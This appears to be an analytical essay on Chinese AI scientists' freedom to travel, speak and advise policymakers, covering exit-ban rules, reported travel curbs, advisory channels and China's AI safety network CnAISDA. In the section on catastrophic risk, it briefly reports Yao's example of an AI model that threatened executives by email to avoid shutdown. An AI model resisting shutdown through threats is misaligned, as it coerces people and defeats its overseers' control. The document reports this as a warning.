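A new State Council regulation on leaving and entering China came into force in September 2026. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the Chinese text with a translation. Under Article 4, the Commerce Ministry and other departments may stop citizens from leaving if they have broken rules on export controls or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets time limits of six months to three years for some other offences, but none for this one. Article 6 requires the authority to give its reasons in writing and explain how to contest the decision. But the authority need not tell the person about the ban if that could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so the person might learn of it only at the airport. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation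 on exit, entry administration* (2026), the official English announcement, covered travel warnings and paperwork but left out the technology clause.

Specialists disagree about how much this changes. Song and Guan read the regulation as creating no general requirement for approval, and say the government still cannot ban people from travelling because of their job or employer alone. CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export-control information, says it gives a clear legal basis for bans whenever national security may be at risk, even where nobody has broken a specific rule. The wording of the technology clause supports Song and Guan's reading, since it requires a violation. But the older Exit and Entry Administration Law already allows State Council departments to stop anyone they believe may endanger national security or interests from leaving, so the broad power that worries CISTEC existed before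 the regulation. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that security offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders will learn how China uses the rules only from actual cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

The best-known exit ban on people in AI came before the regulation. Manus, an AI company founded in China, had moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. While Chinese authorities investigated the sale, they barred two of its co-founders from leaving China, the Financial Times reported. The government later ordered Meta to undo the purchase. The bans concerned the loss of technology and talent, and had no reported connection to anything the founders had said about AI's dangers.

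A further set of rules, on investment abroad, took effect in July 2026. They restrict sending technical staff across borders, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* notes. They are aimed at companies that move teams overseas and are unlikely to be used against a professor flying to a three-day meeting.

### Curbs that nobody has published

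Much of what outsiders believe about travel by AI experts comes from unnamed sources. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province were advising leading AI researchers and executives to avoid the United States. The officials feared that the travellers would reveal how far Chinese technology had advanced, or that the Americans would detain them as bargaining chips. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* stresses that there was no official ban.

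By May 2026 the advice had reportedly become a requirement for some people. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, cites people familiar with the matter who said that certain founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country rather than by rank. In September Bloomberg's sources said that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips (*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, The Business Times, 2026).

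How the approval works is unclear. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that staff handed their passports to their employers, and that some were told this was company policy and others that it was government guidance. Many outlets carried the story in May, but most were repeating Bloomberg, so they add little confirmation. In *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026), Reuters said it could not immediately verify the story. The reports are still plausible. State companies already hold their senior executives' passports, and BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) cites a 2023 Reuters finding that civil servants and employees of state-linked enterprises faced tighter limits on private travel.

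None of these reports mentions AI safety dialogues, and it is not known whether the 2026 curbs apply to the academics who take part in them. Bloomberg did report that China has restricted travel by prominent university researchers for years, so Yao or Zeng may have needed special permission long before 2026. The academics' recent activity doesn't show whether the new curbs apply to them, because the London meeting, the Capitol Hill panel and a Singapore conference on 18 and 19 May all came before Bloomberg's first report. It is also unclear who travelled. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Zhou and Tse on the steering committee, but committee members can do that work without travelling. *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (Tsinghua University's I-AIIG, 2026) includes a transcript of Xue's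 answers to Senator Sanders but does not mention whether he attended in person or by video.

The reported curbs are a more obvious problem for signatories from companies. The head of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed the red lines in Beijing, so they didn't need permission to leave the country. Organisers who want such people to attend now have a reason to hold more meetings in China.

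### One professor's trip to London

Suppose a foreign institute invites a computer science professor at Tsinghua to London in November 2026 to help draft a statement on loss of control. The table lists the steps she would probably face on the Chinese side.

| Step | What she has to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Obtain a letter from the organisers, who are responsible for its accuracy if she uses it to apply for travel documents | Written rule (Sinocism) |
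| University approval | Apply for permission to make the trip | NPR reports the requirement; a political check by her department's party branch is an inference |
| Secrets | Obtain further permission if her work involves state secrets | Written law; whether it covers her depends on projects that outsiders cannot see |
| Passport | Collect it, if the university keeps it | News reports of passport holds on academics; that Tsinghua holds hers is an inference |
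| Slides and data | Leave out secrets, important data and controlled technology | Written rules; a university review of her slides is an inference |
| Border | Leave, unless an authority has told border officers to stop her | Written rule (Sinocism) |
| Drafting | Accept or resist wording that could cause trouble at home | Inference from what past statements omit |
| Signing | Decide whether to sign, and under which title | The approval rule for collaborations may apply; clearing the text with officials is an inference |
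| Return | Give back the passport and report on the trip | Inference from how public institutions usually manage official travel |

Nusca (2026) says in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* that holds on academics' passports have existed for years. Even after a scientist's employer has agreed to a trip, a separate authority can still impose an exit ban, as Song and Guan point out.

The well-documented controls all apply before a meeting starts. Tsinghua could keep a professor from attending without reading the meeting's statement, and it could call the reason a scheduling problem. What happens during drafting is mostly guesswork, but she will need approval for her next trip too, so she has reason to avoid a sentence about surveillance even if no official has told her to.

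Some scientists can evidently get permission to sign, since Yao has done so at every IDAIS meeting. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* gives two affiliations for him, Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The Singapore document lists only the second, and its contributors speak "in their individual capacities". Such arrangements let a university benefit from a professor's standing abroad without having to defend everything he signs.

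### Measuring what people hold back

Researchers have tried to measure academic freedom and self-censorship in China, though mostly among people other than AI scientists. Scholars at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg and the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg compile the Academic Freedom Index by asking experts on each country to rate five things, including the freedom to research and teach and the freedom to exchange findings. A statistical model corrects for strict and lenient raters and produces a score between 0 and 1. China's score is below 0.2, in the lowest band. Because the score covers a whole country, it is the same for a historian of Tibet and an engineer working on chatbots. An AI scientist may well have more freedom than it suggests.

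Greitens and Truex surveyed more than 500 foreign specialists on China about their experiences of repression for *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (2020). About 9 per cent said the authorities had "taken them for tea", a euphemism for an informal interrogation, in the previous ten years. Among those who used archives, 26 per cent had been refused access. The survey relied on what people were willing to report, and its results may not apply to Chinese scientists, who risk their careers rather than a visa.

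*Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2019) compares Chinese respondents' support for the regime when asked directly with their support in list experiments. In a list experiment, respondents see several statements and say only how many they agree with. One group's list includes an extra, sensitive statement. The difference between the groups' average counts estimates the share of people who agree with that statement, without any individual having to admit it. Support for the regime was 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points higher when people were asked directly.

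This is direct evidence of preference falsification, which could distort scientists' statements about AI. The figure may overstate how common it is, because people who hurry through a longer list tend to undercount. The online sample also did not represent the whole country. The questions were about the political system, and a person who hides doubts about the party may still speak honestly about whether a machine could escape control, so the figure does not measure the share of AI scientists who are insincere.

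### What experts may criticise

Chinese experts openly criticise parts of the national AI effort. Daniel Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, collected their remarks from Chinese media. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed programme to build general AI, called the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance". Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, complained of exaggeration and excessive promises. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, said society was wasting enormous resources by continuing to build new foundation models (the large general models on which others build applications). Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned that provinces copying one another's AI projects would end up with overcapacity and bad debts. Even Sun Weimin, the chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration of China, said that large models were still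 far from being real tools of production.

Some of these doubts seem to echo the leadership. In July 2025 Xi asked officials whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and criticizing local spending has been safer since. But Zhu, Mei, Li and Sun all spoke before he did. The collection doesn't show how common such doubts are. Fu calls them the prevailing consensus about large models, citing survey data in which most experts took a negative view. That data came out before any Chinese company had released a chatbot and may be badly out of date.

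Scientists in China may also discuss catastrophic risk. In June 2025 the Chinese outlet Science Net carried Yao's warning about "existential risks", including his example of a model that tried to avoid shutdown by sending threatening emails to company executives. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, called in September 2026 for safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control". *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* (2026), in the party newspaper Global Times, carries a warning from Dong Yinpeng, the chief scientist of a Chinese AI safety company, that some models can already carry out attacks on their own and that more advanced ones could threaten critical infrastructure. It also quotes experts who complained that regulation lags behind the technology. Xue told Senator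 Sanders that China's system for regulating AI "still has weaknesses and problems", and his institute published the remark.

These critics wanted the state to spend differently, regulate faster or demand more safety research, but they took for granted that the party would decide. Xu Zhangrun, a law professor at Tsinghua, the same university as Yao and Xue, questioned the party's authority itself. In 2018 he published an essay attacking the removal of presidential term limits and the growing cult of Xi. Tsinghua suspended him the following year, and in 2020 police detained him for several days and the university dismissed him.

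The distinction helps to explain why loss of control is a safer subject than surveillance. A scientist who warns that a machine may escape human control is blaming the machine, or perhaps an American company, while one who warns that AI gives the police too much power is blaming the party. Demands to slow AI development, the subject of an open dispute in 2026, are harder to classify because they concern means but conflict with a central goal of the state. The 2022 police visit over a paper's title suggests that officials can also change what is allowed without telling anyone. Scientists who remember colleagues being punished in earlier decades have reason to stay well within the permitted limits.

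### Few protesters, few whistleblowers

China has no prominent counterpart to the protest groups that have demonstrated outside AI companies in the United States and Britain. This may be partly because people like the technology. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 per cent of respondents in China said the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent in the United States. *Where are China's AI doomers?*, a New York Times article carried by The Star, links this optimism to free chatbots, useful everyday services and decades of growth in which new technology made people richer. Self-censorship could inflate the Chinese figure, but an opinion about chatbots is less dangerous than one about the party, and other polls show a similar gap.

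The state also discourages critics who might organise. Censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and state media have compared taxi drivers' fears for their jobs to the Luddites' hostility to machines. Trade unions are among the loudest critics of AI in the West, but China has no independent ones.

A group that wanted to campaign on AI risk would struggle to gain legal status. A Chinese association generally needs an official body to sponsor it before it can register with the civil affairs authorities, and few agencies would volunteer to sponsor a protest group. A law in force since 2017 also restricts foreign funding. Foreign non-profits must register with the police or work through a Chinese partner that reports each temporary activity, and Chinese groups may not take money from those that do neither. The law leaves exchanges between foreign and Chinese science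 and engineering institutions to separate rules. Scientific dialogues therefore have a legal route that advocacy campaigns lack, which favours scientists like Yao over activists who share his fears.

Whistleblowing is harder to judge. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left the American developer Anthropic and told the public that people building advanced AI believe it might kill humanity. An employee of a Chinese laboratory who did the same would have to consider trade-secret law, secrecy law and the party's control of the press. The standard cautionary example in China is Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist whom Wuhan police reprimanded in January 2020 for alerting colleagues to a new virus. The authorities withdrew the reprimand after he had died of COVID-19.

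Chinese workers can complain to regulators in private, and the 2023 rules on generative AI give users a right to report violations. Outsiders would probably never hear of such complaints, so the lack of public whistleblowers doesn't prove that everyone inside the companies is content. But without public whistleblowers, the scientists have no movement behind them. If Yao and his colleagues fail to persuade one official, they have to try another, because they can't turn to journalists, courts or voters as American researchers can.

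### Restrictions from the American side

The United States also limits contact. On 25 March 2025 the Commerce Department added 80 organisations from several countries to its Entity List (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities*, 2025). Suppliers generally need a licence to send American technology to anyone on the list. The additions included BAAI, the laboratory that Huang Tiejun chairs. In the Federal Register, American officials accused BAAI of acquiring or trying to acquire American goods in support of China's military modernisation. BAAI replied that its research is open to the public and that it takes part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, 2025). A laboratory can work on safety and still be useful to an army, so both claims could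 be true.

The listing does not make it illegal for an American to meet Huang or sign a statement with him, but it does complicate sharing unpublished technical material, and university lawyers may advise against contact that the law permits. In July 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American computer science, announced a stricter policy. Lead researchers on its grants could no longer collaborate with organisations on several government lists, including the Commerce Department's, according to the University of Kentucky's *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* (2026). They would also have to certify compliance when applying for grants. The NSF planned to start the policy on 1 October 2026, and the lists include many Chinese universities and research institutes, according to the University of Rochester's *NSF Policy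 Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities* (2026).

Joint experiments with BAAI would clearly fall under this ban. It is less clear whether a joint statement counts as collaboration, so a cautious professor with an NSF grant might not sign one. The *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would apply a similar prohibition to federally funded research in general.

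On 23 July 2026 the US Department of War added more Chinese research institutions to its own list of foreign bodies involved in what it calls problematic activities. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of turning scientific cooperation into a weapon, but Beijing weakens that complaint by reportedly deciding which of its own AI researchers may travel abroad. Together, the two governments have made joint technical work riskier than joint statements, which are a weaker form of cooperation.

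## How does a scientist's advice reach Chinese decision-makers?

Chinese scientists can advise policymakers even when they cannot campaign against a policy. They sit on committees, write confidential memos, help draft standards and occasionally speak to the leadership in person. Officials need this advice because they may lack the technical knowledge themselves. *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes CAC staff’s first meetings with companies about the algorithms the companies had registered. The staff reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that the companies had to explain it in metaphors.

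### Committees and drafting groups

The most formal route is through expert committees, such as the national AI governance committee that Xue Lan chairs. Its members agree on a text and issue it with the science ministry's backing. They published eight principles in June 2019, including respect for privacy and "agile governance", and followed them with the ethical norms in 2021. Neither text binds companies, and the committee's ideas gain force only if a leader or a regulator repeats them in a higher-ranking document.

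The CAC consults experts less formally, but on rules that companies have to obey. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, pieced together how it wrote its rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes:

1. A bureau inside the CAC prepares a draft. It consults lawyers, engineers, think tanks and companies, sometimes more than a hundred people for a single regulation. It may ask some of them to write passages, and for some rules it sets up an expert drafting group.
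2. The bureau circulates the draft to the CAC's other bureaus, and then to other ministries.
3. The CAC publishes the draft for public comment.
4. Officials revise it and consult the ministries again.
5. The CAC issues the final rule, often with other ministries as co-signatories.

Experts probably have the most influence at the start, before the ministries have taken positions. Whether a particular scientist is consulted depends partly on which bureau drafts the rule, because bureau heads tend to call people they already know. The CAC's legal bureau seems to have drafted the rules on algorithms and deepfakes, while its cybersecurity coordination bureau seems to have drafted the one on generative AI. In 2023, Sheehan named four scholars as particularly notable in these debates, none of them a computer scientist. They were Xue and another policy scholar from Tsinghua, a law professor, and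 a researcher on delivery workers.

### A lecture to the Politburo

Several times a year, the Politburo holds a study session where an expert lectures on a subject and Xi then gives his views. Paul Triolo writes in DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of specialists' comments, that the sessions are meant both to teach the leaders about the subject and to let Xi tell industry and the bureaucracy what he wants. No other route brings a scientist closer to the top leaders, but scientists cannot apply to speak, because the leadership picks both the subject and the speaker.

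By April 2025 the Politburo had held two sessions on AI. Gao Wen, who directs a large AI laboratory and is a dean at Peking University, lectured at the first in 2018, and Zheng Nanning lectured at the second in 2025. Neither is among the seven people introduced at the start, though both have spoken about the danger. In the 2021 paper about countermeasures, published three years after Gao's lecture, he, Huang Tiejun and their co-authors argued that an AI system able to improve itself repeatedly would end in catastrophe unless people took precautions. At the Shanghai conference in July 2024, however, Gao called general AI a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen wanted research to turn urgently towards safety, according to Sheehan.

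Zheng became known for his work in computer vision and pattern recognition. Helen Toner of Georgetown University inferred from the choice of an "old-school" researcher that the Politburo had no special interest in large language models or general AI. Zheng's field alone is weak evidence for that. He warned publicly about loss of control three months after the session, and he could have said the same to the Politburo. Two writers from Concordia AI thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the leaders had discussed frontier risks. The official news agency published Xi's remarks but not the lecture, so outsiders cannot compare Zheng's advice with Xi's conclusions.

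### Memos that outsiders do not see

An internal reference report (neican) is a non-public memo to officials that can let its author bypass the ordinary chain of command. *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases*, The East is Read's presentation of work by the political scientist Wang Shaoguang, calls it a "highway to the 'heavenly court'".

The present system for sending advice to leaders dates from 1985, according to Melbourne Asia Review's *Does academic opinion matter?*. An author writes a memo that briefly describes a problem, suggests a solution and says who could act on it. Provincial party offices, the Xinhua news agency and certain institutions with the right to report directly send such memos to the party's Central General Office every day. Staff there select and combine the material for classified journals, which circulate among senior leaders. A leader who wants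 something done writes an instruction on the report, called a pishi, and the officials it names are expected to respond. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, directs the General Office and also sits on the party commission above the CAC, the internet regulator. A memo about loss of control would therefore pass through an office whose director also has influence over that regulator.

Leaders can also start the process. *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a study of Chinese think tanks by the German institute MERICS, describes how leaders use pishi to request research, sometimes with funding. Hu Angang, an economist at Tsinghua, has explained United Nations and World Bank reports to the leadership, and then-premier Li Keqiang reportedly signed some of Hu's work with approval. The party has also named 29 "national high-end think tanks" whose reports can go to the top leaders through its Publicity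 Department.

Scholars have personal reasons to write these memos. ChinaFile's *Advising Chinese Leaders* mentions money and other rewards for those whose reports impress officials. Institutes also compete for pishi, which count as proof of influence. There is no publicly documented case of a pishi on an AI risk memo by Yao, Xue or Zeng, though they may have written several such memos. Outsiders could not tell a successful memo from one that nobody read unless someone in the system chose to talk.

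### Think tanks, standards and laboratories

The role of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, is easier to follow. In early 2019 the CAC wanted to understand deepfakes and recommendation algorithms, so it turned to the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a group of companies, universities and institutes that CAICT leads in practice. The alliance created a technical committee under CAICT, which worked with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to hold workshops, draft a pledge for companies and write technical requirements. In January 2020 they began asking companies for examples of software that made or detected deepfakes. By the end of that year the party's Central Committee had listed deepfakes and recommendation algorithms among the subjects that needed legislation, and the CAC issued binding rules in 2021 and 2022.

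Sheehan thinks the committee gave the CAC a place to learn about the technology and try out possible rules. This was an early role, though a smaller one than writing the rules. In September 2023 the alliance set up a new committee on AI *anquan* under Shi Lin, the CAICT director who had led the earlier one, and three months later it previewed a framework for managing AI risk. So when Concordia AI collected good practice with CAICT in 2024, it was working with people who had already helped the CAC prepare binding rules. It is still unclear whether they will do the same for frontier risks.

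TC260 lets experts write parts of its documents. Institutes, universities and companies supply the drafters of a standard, the committee publishes a draft for comment, and the finished standard lists the organisations that took part. The best AI example is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 produced with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency centre. The second version covers loss of control as well as misuse in cyberattacks and in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it sorts risks into grades. Asia Society calls it the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks. Experts who get a danger onto such a list give regulators a category to build tests around. They still have to defend it when the committee turns guidance into a standard. The requirements for generative AI lost their passage on long-term risks at that stage.

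As well as giving opinions, a state-backed laboratory can test a model, show a ministry the results and propose the test as a standard. Sheehan suggested in 2024 that regulators could adopt such evaluations as requirements. In a report that July, Zhou's Shanghai laboratory and a group of influential policy advisers asked governments to fund AI safety research and share the results as "global public goods". A year later the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. In 2026, however, Asia Society found that the technical institutions still seemed to lack the links with the police and with cyber and biosecurity specialists needed to test models under classified conditions. Their evidence on the most sensitive dangers is therefore likely to be limited.

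### Rank and personal access

Some scientists can get a hearing because of their status. Gao, Zheng and Yao all hold China's highest scientific title, academician, which means they are members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the Chinese Academy of Engineering. In 2021 Xi told the Academy of Sciences that its scientists should actively advise the state. The title normally lasts for life, but in March 2026 the Academy of Sciences dropped Liu Guozhi, a former head of the military's science and technology commission, from its list of members amid purges in the armed forces.

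In June 2024 Xi wrote to Yao to praise his work on AI, according to The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?*. The following month Yao said that AI posed a greater existential risk to people than nuclear or biological weapons. An official would find it awkward to dismiss a man whom Xi had just praised in public. But the letter shows only that Yao has standing, and Xi may not agree with him about safety. Scientists who give the opposite advice also have access. Zhu Songchun, head of the state-backed general AI programme, advises the party and has compared the importance of AI development to that of Mao's drive to build nuclear weapons and a satellite.

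Former officials have another kind of access. MERICS notes that retiring officials often move to think tanks, where they can use their old contacts for public causes. Fu Ying, for example, knows how the foreign ministry works and which of its officials to approach, though she cannot judge a model's test results as Yao can.

### When do experts succeed?

Scholars have tried to explain why some experts influence policy and others with equally good arguments do not. Sheehan's "policy funnel" is the only main account based on AI rules. In it, a proposal passes through four layers, though not always in order. An event or a new technology creates a problem. Xi's priorities and party ideology determine how officials understand it. Scholars, companies and journalists argue over solutions, and then ministries bargain over the text. In this model, Xi sets limits but does not write the rules, and experts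 have the most influence when a problem is new and technical, their solution fits what Xi has already said, and no ministry has yet built its work around a competing solution. In 2023 Sheehan thought AI still met those conditions. Several ministries have since acquired large stakes in AI, so experts probably have less influence now.

Two of his cases show different ways that ideas reach regulators. By early 2020 regulators had decided to act on deepfakes. In May that year Tencent, the company behind WeChat, published a report proposing the milder term "deep synthesis", which no state media outlet had used before. The CAC adopted the term in its draft of January 2022. Its definition was about as broad as Tencent's, covering AI-generated text and image editing, so it may have brought more of Tencent's own business under regulation. Advisers can supply a term that a regulator needs, but they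 cannot control how the regulator uses it.

The other case began with sociologists, including Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who had spent years studying food-delivery workers whose routes and deadlines algorithms set. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* used their research in a long article about riders who ran red lights to meet those deadlines and sometimes died. The article infuriated the public, and within a year the State Council had called for better treatment of the workers. The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms also came to include protections for them. Advisers who worked on the rules told Sheehan that the article and the outcry were the reason for those protections.

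In *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (2009), the political scientist Andrew Mertha puts more weight on persuasion. He starts from the older idea that Chinese agencies bend central policy to suit their own goals, and argues that this gives room to policy entrepreneurs, people who invest time and reputation in getting an idea adopted. They succeed when an agency's official duties protect objectors and when their description of the problem wins other agencies' support. His evidence comes mainly from dams. Opponents of a dam at Yangliuhu, in Sichuan, said it would damage a 2,000-year-old irrigation system. This shifted the argument from electricity to cultural heritage and gave the culture ministry a reason to take part, and the province cancelled the dam in 2003. At Pubugou, also in Sichuan, residents wanted better compensation, and between 50,000 and 100,000 of them occupied the site. The government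 treated this as a threat to social stability, sent in the police and built the dam a year late.

If Mertha is right, AI scientists should present loss of control as an *anquan* problem, as many already do, find an agency whose duties cover it, and avoid anything that looks like a protest. A reviewer of his book in Dialogue Earth accepts that entrepreneurs and framing matter but thinks he sometimes overstates his case. His research also dates from before Xi took power, and some scholars now doubt that the fragmented model still fits, according to an essay from the Japan Forum on International Relations. The model still fits AI fairly well, because authority remains divided among ministries with different aims, but journalists and environmental groups have much less freedom to act than they had in 2003.

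Xufeng Zhu, who studies Chinese think tanks, focuses more on organisations than on their arguments. According to a summary of his work by On Think Tanks, influence depends on how closely an organisation is tied to the administration and how readily ideas circulate in its region. The administrative tie matters more for semi-official think tanks, while organisations outside the government have to rely on personal networks. If Zhu is right, CAICT and Xue's institute are better placed than Concordia AI, whatever the quality of their work. This may also be why Brian Tse would want a ministry think tank as a partner. The delivery workers' case fits Zhu's account less well, since Sun worked for one of the best-connected research bodies in China, yet her findings reached the regulators after a magazine had made them famous.

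Mokry (2025), in *Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?*, helps explain such exceptions. She finds that influence depends both on closeness to the state and on whether the state signals that it wants advice, through funding, official documents and speeches. From 2015 the party asked think tanks for more help, and even provincial institutes in Shanghai and Guangdong influenced what Beijing said about reforming the world economy. After 2016 it tightened control over university scholars and signalled less interest in their views, yet a few with strong government ties still shaped its case for new international initiatives. Her cases concern foreign policy statements, which are easier to change than rules for companies. Still, a Politburo session on AI is a clear signal of demand, and it should help lesser-known safety researchers for as long as the leaders stay interested.

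### What access costs

In all four accounts, the system rewards people who work with officials and accept the limits they set. According to MERICS, think tanks inside the party and government have the most direct influence on decisions but the least freedom. Their staff may debate critically, but only among insiders. University institutes have more freedom, though a party committee oversees them and can veto an activity, even if it seldom interferes in daily work. Private institutes have the least influence, often lack data, and have lost most of the independence that might once have made up for this. Unirule, an institute that five economists founded in 1993 to argue for market reform, had to close in 2019.

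Political scientists call it co-optation when a government gives possible critics a recognised role so that they serve it, or at least do not oppose it. Officials don't need to threaten anyone for this to work, because a committee chair knows that if he denounced the government's AI plan in a newspaper, the people who read his memos would lose confidence in him. He also has more access to lose the longer he has served.

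Hayward (2018) objects to judging Chinese think tanks by their distance from the government, and wants foreigners to take them seriously on their own terms. This is fair when asking whose ideas get adopted, since an independent institute that no minister reads can do little to shape AI safety policy. But closeness to officials also affects which ideas experts put forward. *China’s think tanks overflow*, an opinion column in the South China Morning Post, complains that researchers guess what leaders want and shape their conclusions to match. If AI advisers do the same, Xi could hear from many experts and still not learn that most of them thought his priorities were dangerous.

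### Can private advice replace public dissent?

Defenders of the Chinese system can reasonably argue that private advice is more useful than public protest. American scientists can criticise their government freely, but it can ignore them. In a closed meeting, a scientist can be blunt and a minister can change course without seeming to give in.

Mertha's account of the Nu River, in the south-western province of Yunnan, gives this view some support. In September 2003 the environment agency invited more than 70 experts to discuss a plan for 13 large hydropower stations there. He Daming, a professor at Yunnan University, was the only local expert to oppose it. The discussion was supposedly internal, but his view spread quickly. Others also helped to stop the project. A law requiring environmental assessments was due to take effect on 1 December, and the state power company was trying to get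 approval before then. Mou Guangfeng, an official at the environment agency, asked activists for help. Sixty-two scientists, writers and campaigners signed a petition, and journalists publicised it. In February 2004 Premier Wen Jiabao ordered more study, which suspended the plan.

In the Nu River case, as with the delivery workers, experts gave reasons for a change and public pressure made it urgent. The AI scientists have plenty of reasons to offer, but no angry public behind them. An accident could create the same urgency, as ChatGPT did for the rules on generative AI. Without one, officials who prefer faster growth can set aside Yao's advice, and he has no acceptable way to appeal over their heads. On this evidence, private advice can improve a policy that leaders already want, but it is a poor substitute for dissent when leaders do not want the advice.

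That conclusion has a serious weakness, because it may overstate the need for public pressure. The Nu River and delivery cases are well documented because they became public. If a private memo had persuaded a premier to cancel a dangerous project, hardly anyone would know, and researchers could not count it.

A memo written before a policy was announced may not have shaped it, because leaders may have commissioned the memo after making their decision. Leaders also hear the same warning from several people. Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, warned Xi about catastrophic AI risks in July 2023, three months before Yao signed the first IDAIS statement. Shared wording can mislead too. When Xi said in 2025 that AI could be a global public good, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment traced the phrase to the scientists' Venice statement of September 2024. But the Shanghai laboratory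 and its co-authors had used nearly the same words in the title of their report two months before Venice. Xi's speechwriters could have taken the phrase from either text, or from older Chinese diplomatic language.

Better evidence would be a dated memo with a leader's instruction on it, or successive drafts showing who changed what. In China, such documents usually become public decades later, if at all. Wang Shaoguang could reconstruct how internal reports worked because he was writing about historical events. For current AI policy, the best substitute is interviews with people who helped draft the rules, like those Sheehan conducted. But advisers who agree to talk may remember their own role as larger than it was.

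## Why does the state support its scientists' safety work abroad?

Memos to Chinese leaders stay secret, but some of the state's support for its scientists' international work is public. The best-documented example is CnAISDA, the network that represents China in dealings with foreign AI safety institutes. The scientists wanted China to have its own institute, and the state had diplomatic reasons to let them build something like one.

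### A club without China

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies the dangers of advanced AI and in many cases tests models. Britain and the United States announced the first two at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, according to Singer and colleagues.

Britain invited China to the summit despite fierce opposition. A vice minister of science and technology led a delegation of academics to it, and China signed the final declaration. The signatories acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to support an "internationally inclusive" research network.

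The network of AI safety institutes that followed did not include China. Chinese representatives attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but China did not sign the statement in which other countries agreed to build the network. The ten founding members met in San Francisco that November. Kenya and Australia took part although neither had an institute yet, so China's lack of one cannot fully explain its absence. Some Chinese experts joined individual meetings, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025).

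*Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, written by Elmgren and Guest the week of the San Francisco meeting, suggested two reasons why Beijing might hesitate to found an institute. China wanted to lead in AI governance, but founding one would mean copying a British and American invention. China might also found an institute to join the international network and then face the embarrassment of being refused entry. DigiChina reported similar private speculation but could not establish whether foreign organisers had kept China out or Chinese agencies had failed to agree in time.

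### Bids from Beijing and Shanghai

The public push for a Chinese institute came from scientists. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea after Max Tegmark raised it. In July, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly called for one so that China could take part in the growing network. That same month, the party's Central Committee asked for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. According to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later AI Frontiers article by Singer, Elmgren and Guest, many observers then expected China to set up an institute that would test Chinese models.

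Several groups then tried to become that institute. A Shanghai body with a suitable name had appeared in July. Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance launched in September 2024, according to DigiChina. It shortened its English name to "Beijing-AISI", using the usual abbreviation for a national AI safety institute, and hosted a meeting with the British institute in October. Some websites also claimed to represent a Chinese institute, and at least one named no people or organisations.

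Zeng was especially active. He announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed a United Nations audience a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The second name is an exact translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA adopted. Zeng may have proposed the name or heard of a plan already under way.

### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA's website was online by 6 February 2025, and the network held its first event on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit a few days later. Xue's institute at Tsinghua hosted the event with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Yao's second affiliation. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing was in Paris as Xi's special envoy, but the official delegation kept a low profile, according to the website Geopolitechs, whose author attended several side events.

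The network had eight members:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- BAAI
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

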